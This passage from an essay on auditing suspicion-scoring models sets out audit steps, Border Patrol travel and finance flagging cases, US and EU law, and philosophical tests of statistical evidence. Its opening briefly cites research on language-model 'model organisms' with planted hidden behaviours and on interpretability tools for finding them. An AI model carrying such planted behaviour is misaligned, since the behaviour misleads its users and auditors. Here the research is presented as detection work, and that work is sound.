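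These success rates may overstate success on faults that nobody planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) built 61 small language models with seven training methods and found that the method strongly affected how easily internal tools could find the planted behavior. More realistic training often made it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reach a similar conclusion using models with planted demographic biases in medical reasoning, a case closer to biased flagging.

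Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd responses that language models gave to real users, rather than planted behavior. They asked an AI system to predict whether a certain change to the prompt would remove each response. None of the three tools they gave it for reading internal activity improved its predictions. One tool's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

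Researchers tested a suspected cause directly by changing it and running the model again. One model misstated what a piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. The researchers suspected that two misleading names in the code caused the error. When they replaced the names with "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. A full investigation, with five to 15 such experiments, cost one or two dollars.

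All these results come from language models, and most agencies' scoring models are much simpler. Still, the results suggest that an auditor who can edit a record and score it again should do that first, and use internal tools mainly to get ideas about what to edit.

### The order in which to run the tests

An auditor with full access to the model, the records and the seed list could proceed as follows.

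1. Find out how each seed got on the list, and group the seeds by network, district or investigation. This is cheap, and it shows early on whether holding out a group will be possible.
2. Define conduct and ties, sort people into the four groups, and compare the flag rates.
3. Take flagged people who have only ties, remove the ties from their records, and score them again. Then restore the ties and edit other features, such as travel.
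4. Compare the model's list with rankings by number of contacts and by demographics.
5. Retrain the model with whole groups of seeds held out, then with only one kind of feature, and finally with innocent people as seeds.
6. If these tests point to association but no single feature explains it, search the model for proxies.
7. Check random samples of people in the field, including some with ties whom the model did not flag, to learn how many hidden offenders each group contains.

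The first three steps are enough to detect a model like the one in the main example. The later steps are more useful when the flag rates are close or the agency disputes what counts as conduct.

An auditor who sees only outputs has fewer options and should start with people.

1. Assemble a group whose ties to suspects have an innocent explanation, such as defense lawyers, reporters and relatives whom investigators have cleared. Match them with people of the same age, district and occupation who have no such ties, and compare the flag rates.
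2. If the system accepts new records or texts, submit pairs that differ in one fact.
3. If it accepts seed lists, submit one made up of innocent people from the suspects' milieu.
4. Compare the flagged people with a simple ranking by whatever facts are public.

For the first step, an auditor needs to know who was not flagged as well as who was. If 30 lawyers report that border officers keep stopping them, they could be 30 of 40 lawyers who represent terrorism suspects, or 30 of 4,000. Without the total, the auditor can't calculate a flag rate. An agency that refuses to reveal its model or seed list could still give an independent auditor the flag rates for groups the auditor chooses.

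## Whether resemblance can justify suspicion in law and ethics

Even an accurate flag does not determine what an official may do to the person flagged. This question has come up in the United States, where police have stopped drivers because a federal agency found their travel or finances suspicious.

### Drivers flagged by where they went

The US Border Patrol uses license plate cameras to monitor millions of drivers nationwide. An Associated Press investigation by Tau and Burke (2025), *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, found that an algorithm flags vehicles by their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. The officer cites a traffic violation as the reason, and the driver usually doesn't learn about the flag.

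Little is known about the model. Former officials said it flags "abnormal" routes and drivers who seem to be avoiding checkpoints, but the reporters could not find out how it defines an abnormal route. Agents have also treated rental cars, back roads and short trips to the border region as suspicious. Neither the original report nor later reporting describes a seed list of known smugglers. One former official compared the system to the hunches agents used to form from experience, which suggests it is closer to the rules in DHS's Automated Targeting System than to a trained classifier like the NSA's.

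The best-documented stop is that of Alek Schott, who sells oilfield supplies. In March 2022 he drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight about 80 miles from the Mexican border, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove back. A Bexar County deputy stopped him at the Border Patrol's request for allegedly drifting out of his lane. According to Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026), Schott's dashcam showed he had not drifted. Deputies held him for over an hour, searched his truck and found nothing.

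The deputy told Schott that this happens "nine times out of ten". But a former Border Patrol agent told the AP that he had an 85% success rate at finding contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful stop based on plate patterns alone. None of them supplied counts, so the program's precision is unknown.

Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, collects similar cases for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Grace Knowles was on a road trip through several states when an officer stopped her and mentioned her "suspicious travel patterns". She says he doubted she had been in New Orleans because his system had no record of her there, so a gap in the camera data counted against her. In another case, police targeted a man who drove back and forth between Wisconsin and Michigan, where marijuana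 is legal. The company Flock Safety has also advertised software that finds vehicles often seen together, which is association evidence.

In *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, Greenwood (2026) notes that plate readers have accepted uses, such as finding stolen cars. The ACLU's cases come largely from people who complained or went to court, so they can't show how often the flags are right.

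### A driver flagged by his finances

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. In the main case, summarized in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst told the Montana Highway Patrol that Kyle Olson's financial activity fit patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The analyst had also looked at Olson's criminal record. A sergeant stopped Olson in May, citing an obstructed license plate. Authorities charged him with driving under the influence and possessing marijuana with intent to sell.

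This flag may have been right, but nobody outside the agency can tell what it was based on. The published accounts do not make clear whether software or the analyst first picked Olson out, and they mention no seed list. The Border Patrol's parent agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), would not describe its data or methods. It referred only to "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* adds that CBP refused to say how it obtained the financial records. CBP told the AP that a strict policy framework, federal law and the Constitution govern the use of the license plate program.

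### Suspicion of a particular person in US law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a traffic stop is a seizure. In Terry v. Ohio (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a store window and peering in, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, patted them down and found guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search, holding that an officer needs "specific and articulable facts" that make the suspicion reasonable, a lower standard than the probable cause required for an arrest.

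The detective relied on what the men did, whereas Ybarra v. Illinois (1979) concerned a search based on association. Police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin, but they also searched the customers and found heroin on Ventura Ybarra. The Court ruled the search of Ybarra illegal because being near a suspect does not by itself give police grounds to search someone. Finding heroin did not make the search legal, since police have to justify a search by what they knew beforehand. The same principle applies to Olson's stop, whatever officers found in his car.

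Ties to other people can still help justify suspicion. In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the Court let police arrest all three men in a car that contained cocaine and a roll of cash, reasoning that people in a small car are more likely than tavern customers to be in business together. By analogy, sharing a chat group with a suspect would be stronger grounds for suspicion if the group were three people who plan trips together than if it were 500 neighbors.

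The rulings on travel help the Border Patrol more than Ybarra might suggest. In United States v. Arvizu (2002), the Court upheld a Border Patrol stop based on several facts, each innocent alone, including the driver's use of a back road favored by smugglers around the time agents changed shifts. But in Reid v. Georgia (1980), it rejected the stop of an airline passenger because most of the agent's reasons would have applied to a great many innocent travelers. Schott's overnight business trip seems closer to Reid.

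### What a score adds

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's score can make suspicion reasonable. One approach is to view the score as a summary of facts. A judge would then look at the facts themselves and treat the score only as a claim about how much weight they deserve.

A court could also treat a classifier's flag like a tip from an informant. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Police found the man and the gun, but the Supreme Court ruled the search illegal because the caller's accurate description of the man did not show that the caller knew anything about a gun. Similarly, a model can have accurate data about someone's travel and still be unreliable about smuggling. The best evidence of its reliability would be the share of people in a random sample of those it flagged who were in fact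 smuggling. A judge would still have to decide whether 5% or 30% is enough, and the Court has avoided expressing standards of suspicion as percentages.

Laperruque (2026) warns in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that AI may come to replace evidence as the justification for police action. He cites an immigration officer who testified that a raid was based on a lead from ELITE, a Palantir tool, but who did not know what data the tool had used. ELITE estimates whether a person is at an address, not whether they resemble a suspect, but its user had the same difficulty naming specific facts. However, under United States v. Hensley (1985), police may act on another department's bulletin without knowing the facts behind it, if that department had reasonable suspicion. Somebody in the chain must still have the facts, and for a driving-pattern flag that would be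 the Border Patrol.

Courts rarely reach this question because the Supreme Court lets police stop a driver for any traffic violation, whatever their real motive (Whren v. United States, 1996). Schott's case did not settle it either. A federal jury found Bexar County liable on September 28, 2026, but *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centered on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from county policy or custom. If Schott had drifted, the deputy could have stopped him lawfully, but would have needed more than that to hold him for an hour. *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a statement from the Institute for Justice, which represented Schott, presents the verdict as one against a scheme built on mass surveillance.

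Separate rules govern how police get the data. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) describes an October ruling on license plate records. United States v. Miller (1976) is still the leading case on bank records, and it gives people little protection for information they share with a bank.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

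Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. In law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, including their behavior, finances and movements. A model that scored drivers only on their travel, or suspects' friends only on their contacts, would therefore be profiling them.

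The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, provided that the assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A search through a whole population reverses this order, because the system ranks most people before anyone has assessed them.

The Act's ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gave the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status, which the Act forbids. Under the guidelines, a system avoids the ban only if other information plays a real and substantial part, so adding a trivial fact would not be enough. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and it is unclear how much evidence of conduct a system would need. A model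 that mostly counted contacts with suspects but also used suspicious purchases might be legal.

The ban also applies only to crimes, not administrative violations, so a welfare model that looks for overpayments will generally fall outside it. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which would exempt a system like Lavender even if an EU country ran it.

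The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2025. Police systems that predict offending only partly from profiles are legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

The EU Court of Justice had already limited the use of learned models in a June 2022 ruling on air passenger data. EU law lets authorities compare passengers' records with "pre-determined criteria". The court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It worried that a reviewer might be unable to tell why such a system had flagged someone, and that the passenger would then struggle to challenge the result in court.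 It also required the criteria to take account of facts both for and against a passenger.

The ruling does not clearly forbid a model that an agency trains once on past suspects and then leaves unchanged. But the court's concern about unexplained results applies to such a model too, because a random forest with hundreds of trees is hard to explain whether or not it is updated.

### Two flags and four philosophers' tests

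Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over whether statistics about a group can justify acting against one of its members. In a standard example, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Anyone picked at random from the crowd is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet few people think a court should make him pay on that basis alone.

In an invented example, a search for anyone preparing an attack flags two people. The first belongs to a chat group that includes a suspect, which is association evidence. Of the group's 40 other members, two are preparing an attack, or 5%. The second has paid a weapons dealer, which looks like conduct evidence. Of the dealer's 5,000 customers, ten are preparing an attack, or 0.2%.

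Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), asks for evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the act. If an eyewitness sees a man climb the fence at a rodeo, his sneaking in causes the eyewitness's belief that he did. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection to any particular spectator. A flagged payment for a weapon passes Thomson's test if a plan to attack led to the purchase, but not if a hunter bought a rifle for deer season. Shared membership of a chat group passes if the group recruited the flagged person into the plot, but not if the two members joined it to arrange family birthdays. The score does not identify the cause of either flagged fact, so an investigator has to find it.

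David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher propose a test called sensitivity in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief that someone is guilty is sensitive if we would not have held it had he been innocent. A suspect's cousin would be in the family chat group whether or not he was guilty, so a belief based on his membership is not sensitive. Someone with no interest in guns would probably not have paid a gun dealer unless he was planning an attack, so a belief based on that payment is probably sensitive. The same belief about a hunter is not, because he would have paid anyway.

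An auditor cannot test for sensitivity by editing records, because even full access to the model would not show whether an innocent person would have made the payment.

Enoch and colleagues' practical argument is about incentives. They do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake, especially if doing so would lead to more mistakes. But if a court punishes people for what their group does, staying innocent does little to protect them. Under the model driven by ties in the earlier four-group example, a suspect's brother could reduce his risk of being flagged far more by avoiding the suspect than by avoiding wrongdoing. The argument is weaker for secret systems, since people cannot respond to rules they don't know about. But once lawyers and reporters suspect that contacts count, they have a reason to avoid the people they need to talk to.

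In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer rejects the sharp distinction between statistics and individual evidence because all evidence depends on generalizations. We believe an eyewitness because people who had a clear view are usually right. A payment to a weapons dealer is suspicious only because of what we think such payments usually mean. By this reasoning, membership in the chat group is the better flag, since its members are 25 times as likely as the dealer's customers to be preparing an attack.

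I think Schauer is right that evidence about conduct is fallible, like other evidence. But his view does not support using every accurate generalization. He argues that it can be right to ignore ethnicity in airport screening even if it has some predictive value, partly because officials tend to give it too much weight. The same worry applies to ties with a suspect, which are easy to record and overrate.

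Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson, in *Is It a Crime to Belong to a Reference Class?* (2001), question statistical estimates about a person because they depend on which group he is compared with. They discuss Charles Shonubi, whom US officials caught at a New York airport with 427 grams of heroin in his body. To estimate how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, the trial judge relied partly on data about 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, and data about toll collectors would have produced a very different estimate. An appeals court rejected the judge's estimate because the court required evidence specific to Shonubi.

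Both people in the example have the same problem. Suppose the first is the suspect's cousin, and the second is a licensed hunter who bought an unusual amount of ammunition.

| Person | Compared with | Share preparing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cousin | Members of this chat group | 5% |
| Cousin | Members of any chat group with a suspect | 0.5% |
| Cousin | Relatives of suspects | 0.1% |
| Hunter | All the dealer's customers | 0.2% |
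| Hunter | Customers with a hunting license | 0.05% |
| Hunter | Customers who bought that much ammunition | 4% |

Each row could be true, and a larger sample would not make the rows agree. Combining the facts may not help, because there may be only three licensed hunters who bought that much ammunition, which is too few to estimate a rate. In a learned model, the features and weights determine which of these comparisons shape the score. An equally well-built model with other features could give the same person a very different score, so the score partly reflects how the model was built. This is a reason to distrust precise scores for either kind of evidence, but not to ignore large differences that persist across reasonable comparisons.

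### A reason to look and a reason to punish

Much of this dispute is about what a court needs before it holds someone liable. Deciding whom to investigate is different, because an investigation can turn up better evidence. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged person is guilty, $B$ the benefit of looking at a guilty person and $C$ the harm of looking at an innocent one. Looking does more good than harm if

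$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose finding an attacker is worth 1,000 times the harm of reading an innocent person's file. Then reading a flagged person's file is worthwhile if the probability that they are an attacker is above about 0.1%, which is true for both the payment flag and the chat-group flag. If a roadside search does 50 times as much harm as reading a file, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, and only the chat-group flag meets it.

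So the calculation would support searching all 40 members of the chat group to find two attackers. That is close to what police did in Ybarra's tavern, and US law forbids it. I think the law is right. The formula counts only the total harm, but the 38 innocent people would be searched because of someone else's conduct, and they could be searched again if the group had a new suspect. Association evidence can justify reading a file or checking public records. Before officials search or detain someone, they should have a fact about that person that would probably not be true if they were innocent. A penalty requires much more, including proof of the act and a chance for the accused to respond.

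This distinction does not hold when the look itself does serious harm. In February 2025 a Texas officer stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small trucking company, at the Border Patrol's request. As Tau and Burke report, a search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said it was customers' money. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the vehicle, but by then the employer had spent an estimated $20,000 on lawyers. Stops can also turn violent. Police killed 152 people during routine traffic stops in 2024, according to the ACLU.

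People also cannot contest a flag they don't know about. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that in reports on such stops he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge", which conceals where the tip came from. Former officials told the AP that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about its hidden cameras. If charges were dropped, no judge would decide whether the travel pattern was a good enough reason for the stop.
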